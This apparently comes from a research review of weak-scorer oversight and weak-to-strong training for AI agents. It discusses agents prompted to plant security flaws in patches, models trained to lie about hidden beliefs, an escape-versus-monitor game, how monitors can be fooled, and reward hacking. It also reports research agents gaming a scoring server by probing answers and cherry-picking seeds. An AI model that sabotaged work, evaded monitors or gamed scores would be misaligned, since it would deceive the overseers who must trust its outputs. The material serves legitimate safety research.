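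An agent with a perfect record could still be waiting for a valuable opportunity to misbehave. It is usually better to remove the agent's permission to take potentially disastrous actions, or to require approval under a fixed rule. Rahman and colleagues describe security systems that apply such allow-or-deny rules to high-risk fields. These systems don't estimate how often harm occurs, so they need no record of harmless cases, but they protect only against the dangers their designers thought to include.

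## Tests on agents instructed or trained to misbehave

The bound on the violation rate holds even if the scorers give random marks, so only experiments can show how much useful work weak scorers allow at a given violation rate. In most of these experiments, researchers *prompt* a model to misbehave. They can also *train* it to misbehave without being told to. In a few tests they do neither, and the harm comes from an agent pursuing an ordinary goal or covering up a failure.

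### The software test

Overman and Bayati ran their main test on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. For each task, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough patch in 9 to 12 turns, a medium one in 5 to 8 and a minimal one in 1 to 4. The minimal patch was the fallback. There was a 50% chance that the experimenters told the agent to include a security flaw in the thorough patch. They never gave this instruction for the other two patches.

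Ten scorers rated every patch from 1 to 10. Each was a separate call to Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and received the task description, the patch and four Python files picked at random from the repository. Overman and Bayati prompted the scorers to look for anything suspicious, unnecessary or inconsistent with the code's style, without telling them which flaws to expect. The system then applied Calibrated Collective Oversight to these ratings to choose a patch. Submitting a patch written under the harmful instruction counted as a violation. Overman and Bayati also ran every patch against the project's tests to see whether it solved the task.

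| Policy | Violation rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rate stayed within one percentage point of the target for targets up to 15% but fell below the two loosest targets, probably because λ cannot go below zero. At a target of 25%, each harmless patch lowers λ by 0.075, so λ often returns to zero, and any allowance the system hasn't used is then lost.

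All the solve rates are low because the agent had few turns. Developers who publish SWE-bench scores typically allow 25 to 100 turns or more. The tasks were also fairly small, which should make the patches easier to review. SWE-bench Lite excludes tasks whose reference solution edits more than one file, according to SWE-bench's published selection criteria.

With a target of 5%, the system solved 43 tasks, compared with 36 for the minimal patches alone. It also submitted 15 patches written under the harmful instruction. Some of those 15 may be among the 43 solutions, because a patch with a security flaw can still pass the project's tests. If they passed as often as thorough patches in general (29%), about four of the 43 solutions were flawed. That would leave about 39 sound solutions, only three more than the minimal patches provide with no violations.

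Overman and Bayati generated the patches and marks once and then replayed the sequence with each of the six targets, so the results don't come from six separate experiments.

### Other models, panels and fallbacks

Overman and Bayati repeated the test with GPT-5.4 as the agent and its smaller relative GPT-5.4-mini as the scorers, and varied the number of scorers. These are some of the violation rates, averaged over three runs:

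| Target | 1 scorer | 3 scorers | 5 scorers | 10 scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 10.8% | 10.3% | 9.7% |
| 15% | 16.8% | 15.5% | 15.1% | 14.7% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 20.1% | 19.7% | 19.4% |

A larger panel came closer to the target in most cases, but this may be because adding scorers increases the penalty, not because the extra scorers noticed more flaws. If ten scorers all gave the same marks, the penalty would be ten times as large as with one scorer, so λ would need to rise only a tenth as far to have the same effect. Ten identical scorers with a step size of 0.3 therefore behave exactly like one scorer with a step size of 3 if λ starts at zero. A larger step size shortens the early phase, when most excess violations occur. At the 5% target, a single scorer allowed about 21 violations in 300 tasks, six more than the target, and an early phase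 of ordinary length could account for all six. Dividing the penalty by the number of scorers would have separated the two explanations.

An earlier version of the test used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and five Haiku 4.5 scorers with different specialities, such as safety or unnecessary changes. The harmful instruction appeared 30% of the time, and the experimenters fixed the utilities in advance. For target violation rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, the actual rates averaged 6.3%, 10.9%, 15.7% and 19.5% over five runs each.

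The choice of fallback also made little difference to the violation rate. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.4% when the fallback was the minimal patch, 10.7% when it was the patch with the highest average mark, 9.8% when it was the patch whose lowest mark was highest, and 11.1% when it was the patch with the lowest penalty. The paper doesn't explain how to apply the last rule, since the penalty depends on the fallback. Three of these rules can make a flawed patch the fallback, but the rates near 10% suggest this was uncommon with these patches.

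These variations show that the update rule works with different models and settings. No solve rates are reported for any of them, so they can't show whether a bigger panel or another fallback lets the agent do more useful work.

### When the agent becomes more dangerous

Overman and Bayati tested how quickly their method reacts to a change in the agent by comparing it with a majority vote whose threshold adapts to past outcomes. The chance of a harmful instruction was 20% for the first 100 tasks, 80% for the next 100 and 20% again for the last 100.

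| Target and method | Tasks 1–100 | Tasks 101–200 | Tasks 201–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, Calibrated Collective Oversight | 6.7% | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| 5%, majority vote | 8.8% | 18.2% | 4.6% |
| 10%, Calibrated Collective Oversight | 12.0% | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| 10%, majority vote | 12.5% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| 15%, Calibrated Collective Oversight | 14.4% | 15.1% | 14.4% |
| 15%, majority vote | 14.9% | 22.0% | 20.2% |

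Calibrated Collective Oversight clearly handled the change better than the voting method, but the two differ both in how they combine scores and in how they learn from outcomes. The voting method recalculated its threshold from the whole history after every task, so 100 fairly safe tasks slowed its response when the danger rose. Overman and Bayati attribute its overshoot to this slow adjustment. They didn't test a vote whose threshold moved by a fixed step after each outcome, which might have kept up.

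The change in this test was also imposed on the agent. The agent didn't know λ, choose when to misbehave, or try to make its flawed patches score like the fallback. The theorem covers an agent that does these things, but no experiment in the paper includes one.

### Two text-based games

MACHIAVELLI is a collection of interactive stories in which players often have to choose between reaching a goal and behaving ethically. Overman and Bayati used two of them, *Hero of Kendrickstone* and *Pendragon Rising*, without telling or training the agent to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each available action for its expected reward and strategic value in the game, and the violations came from actions that were useful but unethical.

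Five Haiku 4.5 scorers rated the actions for harm, honesty, respect for others' autonomy, fairness and loyalty. The fallback was the action with the fewest violations. Each policy played each game ten times for 100 steps, with λ starting at zero and a step size of 0.1.

| Policy | Kendrickstone: violations | Kendrickstone: reward | Pendragon: violations | Pendragon: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
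| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In Kendrickstone, the system with a 15% target earned about as much reward as the agent without oversight and committed about 40% fewer violations. In Pendragon Rising, the system with a 10% target committed 73% fewer violations but earned 24% less reward.

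In these games, the weak scorers had help from Sonnet 4.5, the same strong model that played the agent. It labelled the violations, and its labels determined the loss after each step and which action served as the fallback. If the model isn't trustworthy, it can mislabel a harmful action, which then becomes the fallback.

The loss could also exceed 1, the maximum that the theorem allows, because it counted violations above the minimum available across 13 categories. The reported strictness suggests that it did. At a target of 5% in Kendrickstone, about six violations with a loss of 1 each could have raised λ to at most 0.6, but λ peaked at 0.82 on average.

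### What the scorers contributed

An overseer can reach any violation rate between 0% and 55% in the software test without scorers, by choosing at random between the thorough patch and the minimal one. If the system submits the thorough patch with probability x, then on average:

violation rate = 55% × x

tasks solved = 12% + 17% × x

For a violation rate of 5.0%, x is 1/11, and the random policy solves 13.5% of tasks. Calibrated Collective Oversight solved 14.3%. Overman and Bayati don't make this comparison, but it follows from their results, and the advantage is similarly small at the other targets. The figures below are numbers of tasks out of 300:

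| Target | Violations | Solved by the method | Solved by random choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 39 | 37.2 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 15 | 43 | 40.6 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 45.0 | 1.0 |
| 15% | 42 | 50 | 49.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 51 | 53 | 51.8 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 63 | 59 | 55.5 | 3.5 |

The method's advantage is between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. The standard error of a solve rate near 14% on 300 tasks is about 2 points, so the results can't rule out that the scorers contributed nothing. Comparing the two policies task by task would reduce this error but requires the individual outcomes. The method scored higher in all six rows, but this is weak support because the rows reuse the same patches and marks.

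Errors in the tests that define a "solved" task are about as large as the advantage. *UTBoost* (2025) found 23 tasks in SWE-bench Lite with inadequate tests, and 28.4% of the patches that passed those tests were wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that this overstates agents' performance on the Lite set by 1.6%. These errors affect both policies without obviously favouring either, but they add noise to a comparison that depends on one to four tasks.

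A panel that recognised every flawed patch could have submitted the thorough patch on the 45% of tasks without a flawed patch and the minimal patch on the rest. If flawed and honest patches solve tasks equally often, it would have solved about 0.45 × 29% + 0.55 × 12% = 19.7% of tasks with no violations. Calibrated Collective Oversight also solved 19.7% at its loosest target, but had a violation rate of 21%.

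The advantage may be small because the scorers reacted mainly to the size or style of the thorough patches. The penalty counts any difference from the minimal patch, so long honest patches may have had penalties about as high as flawed ones. The published results don't give average penalties for the two groups, which would be the most direct check.

The earlier version of the test leaves the same question open. With a target of 5%, the system blocked 78.7% of the flawed patches, but it took the fallback on 66.5% of all tasks. If it also chose one of the two harmless alternatives on 12.2% of tasks, it would have blocked the same share of flawed patches even if it couldn't recognise any of them. Overman and Bayati don't report how often it chose the alternatives.

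A policy of always submitting the medium patch could be a stronger baseline than random choice. The medium patches never contained a deliberate flaw, and the agent had more turns to write them than the minimal ones. Overman and Bayati don't report what share of tasks the medium patches solved. If it was more than 19.7%, this policy would have beaten every version of the method with no violations. An overseer who doesn't know which patches the agent has sabotaged couldn't safely rely on the medium one, but the same is true of the minimal patch that the experiment used as its fallback.

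To set x for random choice, the overseer has to know in advance that 55% of the thorough patches are flawed. The update rule reaches the target without this figure, an advantage these comparisons don't reflect. But the advantage comes from the feedback after each task, which a system with random marks would also receive. Running the update rule with the real marks and then with the same marks shuffled between tasks would measure what the scorers add.

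In the games, the corresponding random policy tosses a biased coin before each game to decide whether to play it without oversight or with the fallback at every step. The method usually did better:

| Game and target | Violations | Reward with the method | Reward with random choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendrickstone, 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 40.5 | −1.0 |
| Kendrickstone, 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 44.6 | +4.4 |
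| Kendrickstone, 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 46.2 | +9.3 |
| Pendragon, 5% | 6.1% | 316.2 | 287.6 | +28.6 |
| Pendragon, 10% | 8.2% | 332.2 | 300.6 | +31.6 |
| Pendragon, 15% | 12.0% | 343.3 | 324.0 | +19.3 |

Relative to the rewards, these gains are larger than those in the software test, but only the gain of 9.3 is clearly larger than chance would explain. Its standard error is about 3.4 if the paper's margins are standard deviations over ten independent games. The gains in Pendragon Rising are between about 0.9 and 1.4 times their standard errors. They also can't be credited to the Haiku scorers alone, because the penalty measures the distance from a fallback that Sonnet 4.5's labels selected.

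In both settings, the system received the loss after every action. The loss came from the experimenters' own record in the software test and from Sonnet 4.5's labels in the games. Overman and Bayati did not test the system with late or noisy loss reports.

### Misbehaviour that was trained in

No published test has used Calibrated Collective Oversight on an agent trained to misbehave. Research on lie detectors suggests that results from models prompted to misbehave may not hold for models trained to do so.

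Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on models instructed to lie and models trained to lie. They told 31 models of very different sizes to give false answers to trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. They also trained 13 versions of two mid-sized models, each with a hidden belief or habit that it denied when asked. One version believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but claimed not to know the user's gender.

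Two detectors read a model's internal activity, and a third used the probabilities the model gave to answers to follow-up questions. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to lies and honest answers, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On prompted lying by the two base models, the three detectors had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models, two of the medians fell to 0.50 and 0.52, and the highest was 0.65.

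The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, still scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because Cooney and colleagues had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. A model that did not reveal its belief in its written reasoning would not have qualified for the test.

The decline may not be entirely due to training. The prompted models lied about trivia, while the trained ones lied about their own behaviour, which could be harder to detect even without training. Cooney and colleagues also found limited evidence that trained models in seven earlier collections believed the opposite of what they said. A model that has only learned to give a false answer isn't lying by their definition, so a detector that doesn't flag the answer as a lie may be correct.

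The scorers in the software test would not fail for the same reason, because they read patches instead of the agent's internal activity. But the test provides no evidence about an agent that has learned to include flaws over many attempts. Such an agent may produce different flaws from one instructed to include them, and its training could have rewarded flaws that reviewers missed.

### How success changes with the capability gap

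Overman and Bayati tested only a few pairings of agent and scorer, so their results don't show what happens as the agent pulls further ahead. Engels and colleagues studied this question in 2025 with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They gave each model two ratings in each game, one as an overseer and one as an attacker trying to defeat oversight. The probability that the overseer wins is:

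P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer with the same rating as the attacker wins 50% of the time, one rated 200 points lower wins 24%, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability separately, with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and finally level off once further ability stops helping. A simple counting game fitted this pattern. They then tested four games that represent oversight problems, using prompts to make the attackers misbehave:

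- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy through discussion and votes. Both sides improved with general ability, and the villagers, who act as overseers, improved faster.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a third judges them. Better judges did better, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat.
- In Backdoor Code, the attacker tampers with a program and the overseer decides whether anyone has done so. Attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did.
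- In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a company and another plays its monitor, with a third narrating the outcome. Monitors improved with general ability, but attackers hardly changed.

The gap in general ability is therefore only part of the explanation. If attackers' ratings stay flat, as in Debate and Wargames, the overseer's chance of success depends on its own ability and hardly on how far ahead the attacker is. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) makes the same distinction for judges used in training, and notes that separating the two explanations requires comparing different judges with similar gaps.

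Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to study *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Nesting helps if the game favours the overseer when both sides are equally able. Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, the final model is 800 points ahead of the first overseer, and overseers have a 400-point advantage against equally able attackers. Direct oversight then leaves the overseer 400 points behind, with a 9% chance of winning. With four steps of 200 points each, every overseer is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 0.76⁴ = 33% of the time. Without the 400-point advantage, direct oversight succeeds 1% of the time and the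 four-step chain only 0.3%.

For a final model 400 points of general ability ahead of the first overseer, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates with the best number of steps:

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The Debate result is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half of the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games.

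These numbers are rough extrapolations. The models in the study had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no two were 400 points apart. The calculation also assumes that the fitted lines continue without levelling off, which may make the estimate for Backdoor Code too pessimistic. More capable attackers did better in that game because they more often produced a program that met the technical requirements. Once a program met them, overseers caught stronger attackers about as often as weaker ones. The stronger attackers' advantage therefore stops growing once they meet the requirements every time.

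The games also give the overseer no safe fallback, so it loses if it misses an attack. If a gate had a harmless fallback and reliable reports of harm, using scorers much less capable than the agent would reduce how much work gets done, but the violation rate could still stay near the target. The capability gap is more dangerous if the overseer also has to judge the outcomes.

A weak overseer may be better able to supervise a stronger agent if it only has to answer simple questions. In *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model broke a user's request into rules and extracted the facts needed to check them, and a logic solver gave the verdict. In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and a hotel stay that starts on the day of arrival. The agent spends $750 but books the hotel from 15 March, when the flight lands on 16 March. A solver given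 both dates will detect this mismatch, which a model reading the whole record might overlook.

The evaluation included agents that invented results when they couldn't complete a task, though they hadn't been instructed or specially trained to deceive. Using this method, a 7-billion-parameter judge detected such deception by 72-billion-parameter agents more than 90% of the time. Ordinary model judges became less accurate as the agents grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

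In the main results, Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of three leading models, so a mistake that the panel and the judge shared would count as correct. The method is also easier to manipulate than they claim. The solver ignores the agent's explanations, but a language model still extracts some of the facts and could be misled. The solver cannot detect a harmful action that breaks none of the rules on its list.

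## Training a stronger model on weak scores

If an agent is trained on scores, and the scorers rate outputs with a certain kind of flaw too highly, the agent learns to produce more of that flaw. Scoring mistakes don't change the agent when the scores are only used to gate its outputs.

The size of this effect depends on how far developers let the model change. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

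training reward = score − β × log(new probability of the output / original probability)

The model that maximises this reward multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 1% of an agent's patches have a flaw that makes them score 0.3 higher than the rest, which all score the same. Training raises the share of flawed patches to 2.7% if β is 0.3, 17% if β is 0.1, and 80% if β is 0.05. A large β limits this increase, but it also limits what the agent can learn from correct scores.

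### Reward-model ensembles

Coste and colleagues used the same scores to select answers and to train a model, a rare direct comparison of a gate and a training signal. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judgement. They trained five reward models with 44 million parameters each on its labels for pairs of answers. The five shared a starting model and training data and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to match roughly how often human raters disagree.

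In the selection test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the system returned the one with the highest combined score. In the training test, the same language model trained on the scores for 3,000 steps. Coste and colleagues looked for *overoptimisation*, where the small models' scores keep rising while the large model's score starts to fall.

In the selection test, taking the minimum score or penalising disagreement prevented overoptimisation even when verdicts were flipped, while taking the plain mean failed to when verdicts were flipped. Compared with a single reward model, all three rules improved the final answers, by up to about 30% with clean verdicts and 75% with flipped ones.

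In the training test, taking the minimum score or penalising disagreement reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty on change (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers. Training therefore exploited errors that selection from thousands of answers did not. It may also have put more pressure on the scores, since there is no common scale for comparing how far the two methods moved the model's outputs.

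The five reward models probably shared many errors because they had so much else in common. Two months later, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that reward-model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing the task well. Disagreements between scorers can't reveal an error they all share, and Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that this shared error can also change which scorers a model should learn from.

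### Performance gap recovered

A model can also turn out better than the scorers that taught it. Researchers call the stronger model the *student* and the scorers that label its training data its *supervisors*. Burns and colleagues measured the student's success by the *performance gap recovered*:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model after training on correct labels. A result of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it matches the ceiling.

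*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) reports results on a set of science questions where the supervisor was right 90.0% of the time and the ceiling was 93.4%, a gap of 3.4 points. A student simply trained on the supervisor's labels reached 91.5%, recovering 1.5 / 3.4 = 44% of the gap. With an improved method, the student reached 92.6%, recovering 76%.

The measure can make a trivial gain look large when the gap is small. On a dataset of human preferences between chat responses, the supervisor scored 48.8%, the student 50.2% and the ceiling 50.8%. The student recovered 70% of the gap but was only about as accurate as random guessing.

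### Learning from several supervisors

Lang and colleagues got their better result by improving the supervisors. Two copies of the strong model, Qwen-14B, argued for and against each answer over three turns. Four copies of the smaller Qwen-7B each read a different debate transcript and learned from correct labels to judge the answer. The student then trained on their average judgement.

Using four supervisors helped mainly when they read different transcripts. On the science questions, the student scored 91.7% with one supervisor, 91.8% with four that read the same transcript and differed only in their random seeds, and 92.6% with four that read different transcripts. The pattern was similar on the other three datasets, although every gain was below one percentage point. The 76% figure overstates how far the student surpassed its teachers, because Lang and colleagues measured the gap from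 an ordinary Qwen-7B model and not from the panel that had read the debates.

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, trained supervisors one after another, so that each concentrated on its predecessors' mistakes. After each round, their method gives more weight to the words or word fragments that the latest model got wrong, and it draws the next model's training data according to these weights. It then combines the predictions of up to five models, with more accurate models counting for more. The supervisors below were copies of Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B:

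| Dataset | One supervisor | Panel | Student of one supervisor | Student of the panel | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 54.0% | 57.0% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| Quartz (cause and effect) | 81.3% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | 61.7% | 64.0% | 62.9% | 65.0% | 65.9% |

The student scored 2.0 to 3.2 points higher when it learned from the panel instead of one supervisor. The panel itself was slightly more accurate than a student trained by one supervisor on all three datasets, so an overseer who only needs answers could get much of the benefit from the panel alone, without training a larger model.

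Agrawal and colleagues also trained supervisors on easy questions and students on hard ones. The student gained 1.3 points on ARC and 2.4 on Quartz. For mathematics, the paper's text reports a gain of 1.2 points, but its table implies 3.9. On elementary mathematics from another dataset, the student scored 76.2%, above the ceiling of 75.7%, which suggests that chance accounts for some differences of this size.

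### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

Supervisors are less reliable on cases unlike those they learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs labeled distorted ones to train a stronger model. For 11 of the 19 types of distortion, the stronger model ended up less accurate than its supervisor.

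Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each while it trains the student. It starts with the cases on which all the supervisors agree and gives them equal weight. Otherwise, an untrained student might favour whichever supervisor happened to resemble its own first guesses. After this stage, RAVEN uses all the cases and updates the student and the weights in turn. These are the accuracies with three supervisors:

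| Images | Weak supervisor | Student of one | Student of three, equal weights | Student of three, RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, different years | 26.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

RAVEN was the best method on all three, but it recovered only about 16% of the gap on average, compared with about 10% for equal weights. Jeon and colleagues report this relative increase as a 55% improvement.

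The method would also be risky with an agent that the overseer doesn't trust. An error that all the supervisors share counts as an easy case, so the student learns it first. The student's own predictions also help set how much weight each supervisor gets, so an agent with bad aims might be able to shift weight towards the supervisor that is easiest to fool.

### When a less accurate supervisor teaches better

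RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, and students of more accurate supervisors tended to do better. Li and Cai prove that a more accurate supervisor doesn't always produce a better student, because a student learns only some of its supervisor's errors.

Imagine a student that can judge patches only by their length and the number of files they change. One supervisor marks down every long patch, and the student learns this bias. Another makes larger errors, but most of them depend on the wording of comments, which is unrelated to anything the student can use. Over many examples, those errors average out. For the simplest kind of student that Li and Cai study, with error measured as an average square:

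student's error = error with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can learn

A supervisor with an error of 5, of which the stronger model can learn only 1, is a better teacher than a supervisor with an error of 2, all of which the stronger model can learn.

Unlabelled cases aren't enough to determine which supervisor should get more weight. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same cases and the same labels from each supervisor. The best weights are 5/8 for the first supervisor and 3/8 for the second in one situation, and the reverse in the other. A few correct labels help a lot, because with m supervisors and n correctly labelled cases, the expected extra error from imperfect weights is at most proportional to (m − 1) / n, however complex the student is.

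Li and Cai's theory covers students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels, such as a simple classifier on top of a fixed model, and all their experiments use synthetic data. They leave open how often accuracy is misleading in practice. Accuracy may have worked well as a guide for Jeon and colleagues because most of their supervisors differed only in their random seeds, so they probably made similar kinds of errors.

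### AI agents that search for better training methods

Anthropic has used AI agents to look for better ways to train on weak labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a test in which a 0.5-billion-parameter model taught a 4-billion-parameter model to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, shared their findings, and recovered 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

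One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.78, resembles the Dawid and Skene procedure. It estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of case and uses Bayes' rule to combine each weak label with the strong model's initial prediction. If the label looks unreliable, the method follows the strong model's prediction. This is useful when the strong model is honest, but it would let an untrustworthy model overrule its supervisor.

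The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. They changed single answers to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. They also tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. In a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, and in a programming task they ran the code, so they no longer needed the weak supervisor. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block them.

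The 0.97 may therefore be too high, but some of the progress was real. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming datasets that were not used to develop it. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming.

Wen and colleagues tried the method that scored 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the range of chance. They suspect they drew out the model's initial opinions poorly, since they asked only for a one-letter choice. The result is weak evidence against the agents' other methods, but it shows that success on small models may not carry over to large ones.

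### Critics that suggest revisions

A supervisor that can't grade an answer reliably may still be able to suggest how to improve it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) comment on answers from Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), which then revised them. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following precise instructions, and from 50.5% to 52.0% on hard science questions.

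Some of this gain may come from having a second attempt, because the experiment had no condition in which the larger model revised its answer without a critique. Jin and colleagues did test misleading critiques. Where possible, they took a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused it on other attempts. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts was right:

| Condition | Instructions | Science questions |
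|---|---|---|
| No revision | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| Revision after an ordinary critique | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Revision after a misleading critique | 88.0% | 83.3% |

On the instruction tasks, most of the gain remained even when the critiques were misleading, which suggests that the second attempt mattered more than the advice. On the science questions, misleading critiques eliminated the gain.

Jin and colleagues also used critiques for training. They kept those that were relevant and led to a correct revision, then trained the larger model to answer without a critique as it would have answered with one. Average accuracy on the instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. Filtering the critiques requires knowing which revisions are correct, and an overseer often lacks this knowledge on the tasks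 where weak supervision is most needed.

A critic can also work alongside a gate without any training. Its comments can lead the agent to submit a better patch, which the scorers then score like any other candidate. But an agent with bad aims could use the comments to learn what the scorers look for.

### Permissions or rewards

A training signal also gives a biased overseer more power than a gate does. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, analyse this in a simple economic model where an agent decides how much to spend on a project. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the agent knows it. The agent wants to spend θ + b, where b is its bias. A weak monitor knows b but not θ, and wants the agent to spend θ + w, where w is the monitor's own bias. The user's loss is the squared difference between the amount spent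 and θ.

The user can give the monitor one of three powers:

- With *approval*, the monitor either lets the agent spend what it likes or imposes a default of 0.5.
- With *permissions*, it chooses which amounts the agent may spend.
- With *rewards*, it pays the agent according to the amount spent, which changes what the agent wants to do.

Approval and permissions are kinds of gate, while rewards are an idealised training signal. Bergemann and colleagues' formulas give the following average losses when w is 0.1 and the agent's bias is either 0 or 0.3:

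| Chance that the agent is biased | Approval | Permissions | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 50% | 0.0450 | 0.0330 | 0.0100 |

Each power is best for the user in one row. With approval, an unbiased agent does exactly what the user wants. But the monitor also approves the biased agent, because it is biased in the same direction, even though the user would be slightly better off with the default (a loss of 0.083 instead of 0.09). With permissions, the monitor forbids a biased agent to spend more than 0.9, which helps the user, and forbids an unbiased one to spend less than 0.2, which harms the user. With rewards, the monitor makes every agent overspend by 0.1, which is an improvement if the agent is biased but makes the result worse if it is unbiased.

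Rewards are therefore the better choice when the agent is likely to be biased and the monitor is nearly unbiased. If w were only 0.02, rewards would be best even if the agent had just a 5% chance of being biased, and the loss would be 0.0004.

Bergemann and colleagues also prove that the user can get a perfect result from a biased monitor by limiting which reward schedules it may choose. Each permitted schedule exactly cancels one possible value of b. If the monitor picks the wrong schedule, the agent sometimes prefers an amount far outside the normal range. The monitor would rather avoid this than shift the agent towards its own preference, so it picks the right schedule. The user only needs to know an upper limit on the size of w.

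This solution is fragile if the monitor can make honest mistakes. If it underestimates b by 0.05, the agent chooses the extreme amount 5% of the time. The analysis also assumes that a single number describes the agent's bias, that the monitor knows this number exactly, and that the agent responds perfectly to rewards. The monitor won't know the bias exactly if the agent hides its aims, and real training often has unintended effects, so the agent may not respond to rewards as assumed. The model is more useful for showing what the choice depends on than for deciding it in a particular case.

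### When a gate becomes a training signal

Developers may later train a new version of the agent on the actions that a gate approved. The scores then shape the new version, even if nobody meant to train on them.

Suppose 2% of an agent's patches have a flaw that makes them look unusually polished, and the gate approves 90% of the flawed patches and 60% of the sound ones. As long as the agent stays the same, 3% of the approved patches are flawed. But if each new version reproduces the mix of patches the gate approved from the previous version, the odds of a flawed patch grow by half with each training round. Flawed patches make up 13% of the agent's proposals after five rounds and 54% after ten.

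Retraining can also help if the gate blocks most flawed patches. But as with the training for human approval that Bowkis and colleagues discuss, the flaws that remain after retraining are mostly ones the scorers miss, so the gate then provides hardly any protection.

Retraining may also invalidate thresholds set on the old agent's cases, because the new agent's cases are not exchangeable with them. The long-run bound in Calibrated Collective Oversight still holds after retraining, unless the agent writes its own fallback and training introduces flaws into that fallback too.

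Developers can reduce these risks by auditing a random sample of approved actions before training on them. They can also reserve some scorers for checking the new version and use only the others to select training data. If scores rise on the scorers used for training but stay flat on the reserved ones, the agent has probably learned to get higher scores without doing better work. This check fails if both groups miss the same errors, so the reserved scorers should use different information or a different kind of test.
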